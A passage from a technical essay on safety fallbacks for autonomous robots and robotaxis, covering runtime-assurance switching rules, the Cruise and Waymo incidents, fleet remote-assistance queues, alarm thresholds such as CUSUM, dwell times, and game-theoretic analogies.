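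A pedestrian who knows that the robot will move on with probability *p* gains nothing on average by stepping out when *p* is 1/20, and loses on average when *p* is higher. On an otherwise clear road, a robot that always stopped would earn 4 points a round if pedestrians always stepped out. If the 1-in-20 rule kept everybody on the pavement, the robot would earn 10 points a round and never have to carry out the threat.

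Game theorists call this commitment. One player fixes a strategy first, and the others choose their best response to it. A per-step rule can't produce this strategy, because once somebody has stepped out, stopping is better in every way. The robot has to act on a random draw even when it has good reason to ignore the result. Pedestrians must also be unable to see the result before they decide, or they would step out on the 19 occasions in 20 when the robot was going to stop.

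People also have to believe the threat. A robot that follows the rule would stop for 20 people in a row 36% of the time, so people who watch it for a while can hardly tell it from a robot that always stops. The operator would have to publish the rule or let people see the robot carry it out.

The obvious objection is that the threat puts someone in danger. If one pedestrian in a hundred steps out anyway, because they are a child, are distracted or have never heard of the rule, the robot drives at a person in one of every 2,000 encounters. A shield would forbid this, however rarely it happened. For a delivery robot this objection is decisive, because the firm gains a few points by endangering someone who may not have known about the threat.

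An agent can, however, randomise among actions that are all safe. Suppose the robot always stops in time, but can stop either well back, leaving the pedestrian's path clear, or further forward, blocking it. A shield would allow both. If the pedestrian loses 3 when the path is blocked, the robot must block it with probability 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, to remove the temptation. Randomising this way can earn the robot more by keeping the road clear. Randomising among safe actions earned nothing extra under the per-step limit on risk because that analysis left out people who adapt to the agent's strategy.

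Safe penalties are weaker, so the robot has to use them more often. If the pedestrian loses only 0.5 when the path is blocked, the required probability rises to 67%. If every safe response suits the pedestrian, the robot has no deterrent, and the operator has to accept the interruptions or choose another route.

### What planning for reactions requires

All these methods need a model of how other people respond, and a small error in the model can undo the result. The 1-in-20 figure depends on a gain of 1 and a loss of 19. For a pedestrian in a hurry who gains 2, the required chance is 2/21, nearly twice as high. Under the 1-in-20 rule, that pedestrian still expects to gain 0.95, so they step out every time.

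The learning algorithms make weaker assumptions, but ordinary learners can violate even those. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider a partner who uses fictitious play, responding to the average of everything the other player has done so far. If drivers reasoned this way and had seen the robot give way 1,000 times, the robot might need about 1,000 rounds of different behaviour to change their minds, and after 10,000 rounds of giving way it might need 10,000. Such drivers are not flexible in de Farias and Megiddo's sense, because no fixed trial length is always long enough.

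Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every partner, even if the partner always forgives past mistakes and will eventually cooperate with a player who sticks to one strategy. If the learner keeps exploring forever, the partner can hold off cooperating each time until just after the learner has probably moved on. If the learner eventually settles on one action, some partner would have cooperated only if it had settled on a different one. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for good reasons of their own, which would rule out such contrived behaviour, but they leave algorithms that use this assumption for future work.

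The agent also needs enough repetition. With the two-thirds rate, halving the shortfall per round takes eight times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter's algorithm has a much weaker guarantee, and halving its bound takes 1,024 times as many. How long those rounds take depends on how fast people react. De Farias and Megiddo's example of a reactive environment is an airline whose prices affect what its rivals charge, and an airline can try many prices in a year. If drivers take a month to adjust to a new kind of robot, the agent can run at most twelve trials in a year.

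Finally, the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent who secretly picks a sequence of heads and tails and becomes easy to beat only if the player's opening moves match it exactly. If the sequence has 20 moves, a player who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it and cannot try again. They conclude that in some environments any algorithm that learns must make fatal mistakes, so they define a strategy's value as the average reward it can secure from any history, including the worst.

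That definition, like the regret bound for the Golden Handcuffs agent, doesn't count irreversible damage. If one badly judged trial led the town to ban the robot, every policy's value would then be zero, so the banned robot would appear to have done as well as possible. A shield that models only positions and speeds can keep the robot from hitting anyone during its trials, but it can't prevent a ban.

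## Whether the fallback is safe when it is called

So far, waiting has carried no risk for the delivery robot. That is plausible at the kerb but not halfway across. Suppose the robot discovers that the road is busy only once it is in it. Carrying on has the usual 2% risk of an accident, while stopping has a 3% risk because drivers don't expect an obstacle there. A robot that always carries on still has an average risk of 0.48% a round. A robot that stops whenever the road is busy has an average risk of

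0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.68%

The switch therefore raises the risk by about 40% and reduces the reward by 12%, even though the monitor makes no errors. A trigger set at a risk of 1% would fire in exactly the rounds where stopping does harm.

The problem may not show up in accident records. Suppose half of the alarms come while the robot is still at the kerb, where waiting is safe, and half when it is in the road. The average risk with the fallback is 0.08% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.38%. That is lower than the 0.48% risk without it, so an operator would conclude that the fallback works. But a robot that waited at the kerb and carried on once it was in the road would have a risk of only 0.08% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.28%.

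### Handing over too late

A common switching rule simulates the task policy for a fixed time ahead and hands control to the fallback if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this rule can act too late. Their first counterexample has three states. The fallback can keep the system in the first state, but the task policy moves it to the second. The second state is safe in itself, but from there both policies lead to the third, an accident. A one-step simulation from the first state reaches only the second, so the rule lets the task policy act. The fallback takes control on the next step, when it can no longer prevent the accident.

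Because of inertia, a car on any road can reach a state from which the fallback cannot prevent a crash. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Once a second, its monitor checks whether the task policy would hit anything in the next second. At 15 metres from a wall, the monitor predicts no collision, so the task policy keeps control. At the next check, the car is 5 metres from the wall and the monitor switches to the fallback, which brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car reaches the wall before they act.

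Checking two seconds ahead would save this car if its brakes responded at once. But at 30 metres per second it would need 90 metres to stop, which is three seconds' travel, so the two-second check would fail too. Miller and colleagues point out that a longer lookahead does not solve the problem in general, because the path from the point of no return to the accident can always be longer than the lookahead.

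The remedy is to hand over before the task policy leaves the recoverable states, which makes the system safe by the same induction as for shields. But this rule can be too cautious, as their second counterexample shows. Suppose a robot has to cross a tram line and its fallback is to stop. Stopping on the rails is dangerous, so the middle of the crossing isn't recoverable. Under this rule, the robot therefore never sets off, even if the task policy would always get it across.

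Miller and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to find the switching rule. The learner earns a reward at each step, for example 1 point for using the task policy, and for entering an unsafe state it loses

*r*ₘₐₓ / (*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*))

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest reward for one step, *γ* is the discount factor and *n* is the number of states. This penalty outweighs everything the system could earn in an endless run. If the best rule under this scoring has a value of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule earns more. In the experiments, the length of an episode took the place of *n*. With a discount factor of 0.995 and episodes of 150 steps, the penalty is about 424 points.

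The tests used simulated vehicles and aircraft that had to follow a leader closely. The learned rule was safe in all 13 of its tests, while two lookahead rules caused violations in three of their 25. In the aircraft tests, the learned rule left the task policy in control 86 to 89% of the time, compared with about 65% for the lookahead rules. In a test with an obstacle on the ground, the learned rule left the task policy in control only about 53% of the time, compared with 78% for the stricter lookahead rule.

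Miller and colleagues attribute the three violations to late handover, but all three came in the cruise-control tests, where the lookahead rules already used the recoverable set. A starting position outside that set could explain them instead. The proof also covers only the best possible rule, whereas training finds an approximation, so Miller and colleagues had to test the trained networks and pick a safe one. Unlike a certified override, a rule that lets the robot onto the tram line relies on the task policy to get it off again.

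### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

Robotaxi companies use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state that a fallback should reach. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. The industry document that defines the term requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be minimal. Koopman uses reports by outside investigators to reconstruct a crash in which the attempt to reach this condition made a pedestrian's injuries worse.

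On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake just before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. It stopped early only because its software detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

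Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either pulled over or kept the car still, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and replaced it with a version that would have kept the car still.

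The fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. The pedestrian was too close to the car for its lidar (a laser sensor) to detect her properly, the tracking software had lost her, and the collision detector relied on the tracking. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. A proof that pulling over is safe after a side impact would not have helped, because the car was not in the situation its software reported. The investigators found no hardware or software fault. For Koopman, this shows why engineers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as its makers intended but the intended behavior isn't good enough.

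Fallbacks for rare events are also hard to test on the road. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 100 test cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would take 2 to 20 years, on average, to have one such collision.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car not move until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. A short wait for remote staff would be worth the disruption to traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have preferred a quick pull-over because earlier robotaxis had drawn intense criticism for stopping and blocking streets.

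### Waymo's stalled cars

Two years later, cars that stopped and waited for a person caused a different kind of failure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes stops and asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go on. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

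According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

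Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

That percentage is reassuring about individual cars but is a poor measure of their effect on the city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000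 cars nationwide. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, first responders must be able to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds.

In this case, the task policy could usually have handled the junction, and the request for help created the hazard. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had already been arguing for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that the stopped car must meet. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition. Smith also notes that if the power cut had taken down wireless networks, the cars could not have asked anyone for help.

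### When many cars ask for help at once

A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. In an invented example, a company has 800 cars, and its remote staff can clear 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, so the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute and the cars get quick answers. In a blackout, each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving, so the fleet initially sends 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can clear.

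The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. The staff release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for 20 minutes before it asks again, so at most 20 × 20 = 400 cars can be moving at any time. The other 400 stand still, and each waits 400/20 = 20 minutes for an answer.

| Driving time between requests | Requests a minute before the queue builds up | Cars standing still in the long run | Wait for an answer |
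|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | Few | Short |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The staff can just keep up if cars drive for 40 minutes between requests, and any shorter interval produces a lasting queue. A trial with one car would not reveal this, because even in the blackout one car uses only a four-hundredth of the staff's capacity. Records from ordinary days are also misleading, because the cars then need help at unrelated times. A blackout gives them all the same problem at once, and people who provoke stops on purpose could do the same.

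Stalled cars can also make the queue worse. If they block streets and each request takes 50% longer to resolve, the staff can clear only about 13 a minute, and 533 cars stand still, each waiting 40 minutes. According to Smith, delays could also spiral if requests are poorly sorted and assigned, or if robotaxis block one another, as some did during the blackout. The staff may then have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

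### Gridlock in July 2026

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, this time among heavy traffic and crowds. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled, more than 30 of them in the only parking area for the show, and that public shuttle buses got stuck in the resulting traffic. The president of the firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line can't work out how to proceed, the cars behind it stop moving too.

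*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Clearing them took hours. Bastani's shielding method requires the fallback to end in a state that the system can keep safe indefinitely. An electric car waiting in traffic is not in such a state, because it is using up the charge it needs to move out of the way.

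On 8 July, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In some cases the cars failed to recognise an emergency, which a better fallback alone would not fix. NHTSA called the problem a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used about Cruise, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It said it would arrange meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns.

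The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the target was clearly Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that by the end of July federal officials had also opened a public docket to update their guidance on emergency responders, remote assistance and what cars should do after a crash.

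### Checking the handover

Engineers who rely on a certified override can deal with late handovers by including inertia and delay in the recoverability check. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Engineers can verify the fallback and its boundary thoroughly in advance, or they can simulate the fallback during operation, as Bastani does, and keep the most recent safe path ready. Checks against a precomputed boundary are quick, but Jäger and colleagues point out that they are only as reliable as the calculation behind them.

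A system can also have more than one fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) combines two that rely on different assumptions about the surroundings. One guarantees that the car will reach a goal safely, and the other guarantees only safety. Each takes over while the conditions it needs still hold. A robotaxi could use the same design to pull over when it knows what is around it and to stay still when it doesn't.

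A fallback can meet its safety condition and still be unsafe if the condition is too narrow. If the condition covers only collisions between moving vehicles, a stopped car blocking a fire engine counts as safe. The condition also has to cover the time the agent spends waiting for a human to reply, and what happens if no reply comes.

### Estimating the fallback's risk

If an agent switches policies based on estimated risk, its designers need a risk estimate for each policy. The fallback can then take over only where it lowers expected harm by enough to be worthwhile, as in DESTA. Suppose a robot faces a 2% risk if it keeps going across a busy road. Waiting at the kerb removes that risk, but stopping in the middle of the road raises it to 3%, so a robot that is already there should keep going. Ordinary operation provides little data on how the fallback performs in states like this, but designers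 can collect more by deliberately starting the fallback in those states in a simulator or on a closed track.

A limit on total risk must also count the fallback's accidents. The best policy under the earlier 0.2% limit was to carry on in 30% of busy rounds and wait in the rest. If the waiting takes place in the road, its true risk is

0.08% + 0.06 × 2% + 0.14 × 3% = 0.62%

or about three times the limit. To meet the limit, the robot would have to stay at the kerb in seven rounds out of twelve, without knowing whether the road is clear, and carry on whenever it sets off. It would then earn 6.5 points a round instead of 9.16.

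The conservative rule from bandit problems has a similar weakness, because an agent that does nearly as well as a harmful fallback can still do harm.

### Planning for the whole fleet

A fleet operator can treat the number of waiting cars as part of the state. In the invented blackout, the staff can keep up with at most 400 cars, so a company preparing for one could limit itself to 300 cars in the area, which would send 15 requests a minute. It could instead arrange to call in more staff quickly, or have the cars send requests less often. Since the blackout, Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. These measures are well suited to another power cut, but they couldn't be expected to prevent the July gridlock, which began with crowds and traffic.

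The trigger for suspending a fleet's service has to fire while most cars can still move, just as a car has to brake while it still has room to stop. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the invented queue, about 160 cars would be standing still after 10 minutes and about 370 after 55. Calling cars back also takes time, partly because they may have passengers. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager told the city the company had let riders finish their journeys instead of cancelling them at once.

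Only a test with many cars would show whether such a plan works. Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to require companies to prove through testing that they can cope with unusually heavy traffic and clear disabled cars quickly, EVwire reports. The city cannot impose this requirement itself.

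State approval has so far involved a narrower check. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion in August. It records that the commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked streets in the blackout. The staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They said the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for safe operation on public roads.

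## How many alarms justify a switch, and when to switch back

A safe fallback still does harm if the monitor triggers it too often. The frequency of unnecessary switches depends on the monitor's error rates and on how rare the hazard is.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe steps, and that one step in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 steps, 100 are hazardous and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms on the other 99,900. So 90 of its 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. The delivery robot's alarms were far more reliable only because busy rounds were common.

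A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the agent wait one step, but much more if it triggers a permanent switch. With a 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one over 500 safe steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or 99.996%, and the first one comes after 50 steps on average. Switching permanently on a single alarm would therefore end nearly every run, typically with about 90% of the work still to do.

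### Waiting for a second alarm

The designer can require two alarms within three steps. If the monitor's errors are independent from step to step, the chance that three safe steps produce at least two alarms is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

and the chance of catching a hazard that lasts three steps is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97%

If one three-step window in 1,000 is hazardous, the trigger is now right about 45% of the time.

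| Trigger | Chance of a false switch in 500 safe steps | Chance of catching a three-step hazard | Average steps to catch a lasting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99.996% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| Two alarms in three steps | 32% | 97% | 2.2 |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.4% | 73% | 3.7 |

The 0.12% figure is for a single window, and a 500-step run contains 498 overlapping windows. The two-alarm rule therefore still fires by mistake in about a third of safe runs, which is too often for a switch that can't be undone. It also misses more than 90% of hazards that last only one step.

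In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a robot arm's monitor raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for a fixed number of consecutive video frames, so one noisy frame can't stop the robot.

This calculation is wrong if errors are correlated. Low sun that degrades a camera's image in one step will probably degrade it in the next. If false alarms still occur on 2% of safe steps, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the false-alarm rate per window is about 1.5%, nearly thirteen times the rate for independent errors. Misses can cluster too, for example when fog hides a hazard for all three steps. In the extreme case, where the monitor repeats the same answer throughout the window, the false-alarm and detection rates return to 2% and 90%, and requiring a second alarm only adds delay.

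Agreement between signals is more informative when they go wrong for different reasons. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its planned actions are, and predicts a failure only if both scores are above their thresholds. This gave far fewer false alarms than acting on either score, and still predicted 91% of failures. But the paper suggests acting on either score where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic movement with one for lack of progress, and warns that acting on either may increase false alarms.

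### Adding up the evidence

Counting alarms in a window is a simple case of a sequential test, which adds up evidence as it arrives. The standard version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its running total as

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

where *ℓ*ₙ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the latest signal is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. The trigger fires when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. Because the total never goes below zero, a long quiet period can't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

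For the monitor above, an alarm adds ln(0.9/0.02), or 3.8, and a silent step adds ln(0.1/0.98), or −2.3. With a threshold of 5, CUSUM is exactly equivalent to the two-in-three rule. An alarm, a silent step and another alarm bring the total to 5.3, while an alarm followed by two silent steps brings the total back to zero.

CUSUM is more useful when the signal is a graded score, because many small deviations can then add up. Xie and colleagues simulate a signal whose average rises by only a tenth of its standard deviation, too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it raises a false alarm long before the change.

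When false alarms are rare, the expected delay is roughly

ln(average time between false alarms) / *D*

where *D* is the average amount of evidence that one observation adds once the hazard is present. For the monitor in the example, *D* is about 3.2, so making false alarms ten times rarer costs less than one extra step. For the faint signal, *D* is 0.005 and the same improvement costs about 460 observations. Patience is therefore cheap with a sharp monitor and expensive with a weak one.

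*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule has the shortest delay for every time a hazard might begin. Lorden instead fixed the average time to a false alarm and minimised the worst-case delay. He proved that CUSUM is close to optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare, and later work showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. If the aim is to catch the hazard in the step where it begins, the best rule uses only the current signal. That rule suits a designer who expects the first hazardous step to cause irreparable harm.

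An operator who knows how often hazards arise can calculate the probability that one is present. Suppose a hazard begins with probability 1/1,000 at each step and then persists. One alarm raises the probability from 0.1% to 4%, a second in a row to 67%, and a third to 99%. Albert Shiryaev showed that switching when this probability passes a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm.

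All these tests require the designer to know how the signal behaves with and without the hazard. For correlated signals, Xie and colleagues describe a version that evaluates each observation given the earlier ones. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another but detections remain independent, a second consecutive alarm adds only ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.6, instead of 3.8. Error rates may also change after calibration. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their robot monitors' thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, one monitor's false-alarm rate was about 7% and another's averaged 26.5%.

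### When to return

Each step without an alarm is evidence against a persistent hazard. If two alarms in a row have raised the probability of such a hazard to 67%, one silent step lowers it to about 17% and a second to 2%. This works only if the monitor can still detect the hazard while the fallback is in control. If the fallback stops a robot, for example, the monitor gets no further evidence about whether the brakes are slipping.

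Designers can set one threshold for switching to the fallback and another for switching back, as Neural Simplex does for its rover. For example, if control passes to the fallback when estimated risk rises above 0.6 and returns only when it falls below 0.4, an estimate that wavers between 0.45 and 0.55 never triggers a switch. With a single threshold of 0.5, the same estimate would trigger switches repeatedly.

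Another option is to set a minimum time in the fallback, which makes it easy to calculate how much time false alarms take up. If a single alarm triggers the fallback and each fallback lasts ten steps, the agent works for 50 steps on average between false alarms and spends about 17% of its safe time in the fallback. Under the two-in-three rule, the agent works for about 1,300 steps on average between false switches and spends only 0.8% of its safe time in the fallback.

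### Two stable policies, one unstable system

Switching too often can be dangerous even if both policies are safe on their own. Suppose a robot has a sideways error, its distance from the path, and a heading error, and that two policies correct them as follows:

- Policy A removes the sideways error, but the new sideways error is twice the old heading error. The heading error becomes zero.
- Policy B removes the heading error, but the new heading error is twice the old sideways error. The sideways error becomes zero.

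Either policy alone brings the robot's heading and sideways errors to zero within two steps. But if the robot starts with a heading error of 1 and the policies alternate every step, the error doubles each time. Policy A turns the heading error into a sideways error of 2, B turns that into a heading error of 4, and after ten steps the error is 1,024. If each policy kept control for two steps at a time, the error would fall to zero.

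*Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that researchers have found many such systems. An engineer can establish that a system with two variables is stable by checking every constant and every repeating pattern of switches, but, as the title states, that is not enough in general.

The usual remedy is a minimum *dwell time* between switches. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that for stable linear systems the switching only needs to be slow on average. Their condition is that in any period of length *T*, the number of switches *N* satisfies

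*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T*/*τ*

Here *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀ allows for occasional bursts. The proof gives each policy a measure of error, similar to energy, that shrinks at a rate of at least 2*λ* while the policy is in control. The two policies measure error differently, so a switch can multiply the figure by up to some factor *μ*. After *N* switches, the error measure is at most

*μ*ᴺ × e^(−2*λT*) × its starting value

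which tends to zero if *τ* is greater than ln(*μ*)/(2*λ*).

For example, if each policy halves the measure every second and a switch can at most quadruple it, two seconds of control offset one switch, so the average dwell time must exceed two seconds. A system that is stable in the long run can still become unsafe during a burst of switches. Five quick switches could multiply the measure by 4⁵, or 1,024, before it starts to shrink.

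A strict minimum time for every policy would create a different danger, because the task policy would stay in control until its time was up, even if the trigger fired. Hespanha and Morse raise a related objection for nonlinear systems, where a badly matched controller can send the state to infinity before its minimum time is up. The designer can avoid this danger by applying the minimum only to the fallback. If each retreat lasts at least *K* seconds, the system makes at most two switches every *K* seconds in the long run, so the average dwell time is at least *K*/2. In the example, retreats of slightly more than four seconds would be enough, and the trigger could still fire at any moment.

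A gap between thresholds can have the same effect. In Hespanha and Morse's supervisor, another controller takes over only when its error score, multiplied by 1 + *h*, is no higher than the current controller's. The guaranteed average dwell time is proportional to ln(1 + *h*), so raising the margin *h* from 10% to 50% more than quadruples it. The theorem assumes that every policy is stable when used alone, which may be unproven for a learned task policy. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, add that when switching signals arrive late, stability requires a limit on the delay as well as a minimum average dwell time.

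### Price wars that end on schedule

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm could profit by secretly producing more than its share. The others can't see its output, only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. Cooperation corresponds to the task policy and competition to the fallback.

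In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every firm knows that a low price only reflects weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because each would cheat if low prices had no consequences. Repeated price wars are therefore compatible with a cartel that works as intended.

Suppose the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each retreat lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. The firms then cooperate for 40 weeks on average between retreats. If cooperation earns a firm an extra *g* a week, their formula gives its total value as

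*g* / (1 − *β* + (*β* − *β*ᵀ)*F*)

where *F* is the weekly chance of a retreat, *β* is the weight on next week's profit relative to this week's, and *T* is one more than the number of weeks in a retreat. With *β* = 0.999, cooperation is worth about 801*g*. If the first low price ended it for good, it would be worth only about 38*g*.

This comparison holds the trigger price fixed. But a permanent retreat is a stronger deterrent, so the firms could reserve it for much lower prices. Green and Porter don't prove that a temporary retreat is always best, and people may not choose one. In a laboratory test of the theory, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones.

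The analogy holds for the harm of responding permanently to a signal that will sooner or later give a false alarm, but not for how long the retreat should last. Green and Porter's firms retreat for long enough to make cheating unprofitable. A mechanical fault such as a slipping brake can't be deterred, so the length of the retreat should depend on how long the hazard usually lasts.

### People in a noisy prisoner's dilemma

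Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond to ambiguous bad signals by having 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players saw the resulting action but not the one their partner had chosen. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice.

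In the noisy games with a benefit of 4 points or more, players cooperated again after a partner's first defection 63 to 67% of the time, compared with 42% in a control group with a benefit of 8 and no errors. The most common cooperative strategies in the noisy games were to retaliate only after two or three bad rounds, and many players explained that they had thought the first defection was an error.

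The researchers also calculated what various strategies would earn per game, on average, against the mix of strategies that people actually used.

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect for good after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Defect for good after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
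| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after the partner's last three moves were defections | 0.90 | 8.44 | 14.53 | 29.56 |

With a benefit of 8, a player who stops cooperating for good after one defection earns 23.99 points. Waiting for three bad rounds before stopping adds about 5 points, and so does forgiving quickly, as tit-for-tat does. Doing both adds little more. A designer who can't make a switch reversible can therefore recover much of the loss by requiring more evidence before switching, and one who can't wait for evidence can recover it by switching back soon. Never switching back would lose more points in games much longer than eight rounds.

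With a benefit of 3, always defecting earns the most and the most patient strategy earns the least, because cooperation is worth too little to make up for the losses that patience allows.

FORRT's replication database records one successful repeat of the experiment, under the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Noise can reduce cooperation. In the original study, players cooperated in 78% of rounds when there were no errors, 82% when the error rate was 1/16 and 59% when it was 1/8. Bereby-Meyer and Roth, in *The speed of learning in noisy games*, found that random variation in payoffs made people much slower to learn to cooperate, even though they could see each other's moves perfectly. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that noisy payoffs inhibit cooperation.

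These results support patience only under the experiment's conditions. The errors were independent, the players knew the error rate, and a player who left a defection unanswered lost a few points that they could win back in later rounds. A monitor for rare accidents may meet none of these conditions.

### Missed hazards against needless switches

After one alarm, the chance of a real hazard is about 4%, which means about 22 false alarms for every true one. Switching at once is therefore worthwhile if one more step of exposure to a real hazard would do more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless switch. After a second alarm in a row, the chance is 67%, and switching is worthwhile if that exposure would do more than about half as much harm as a needless switch.

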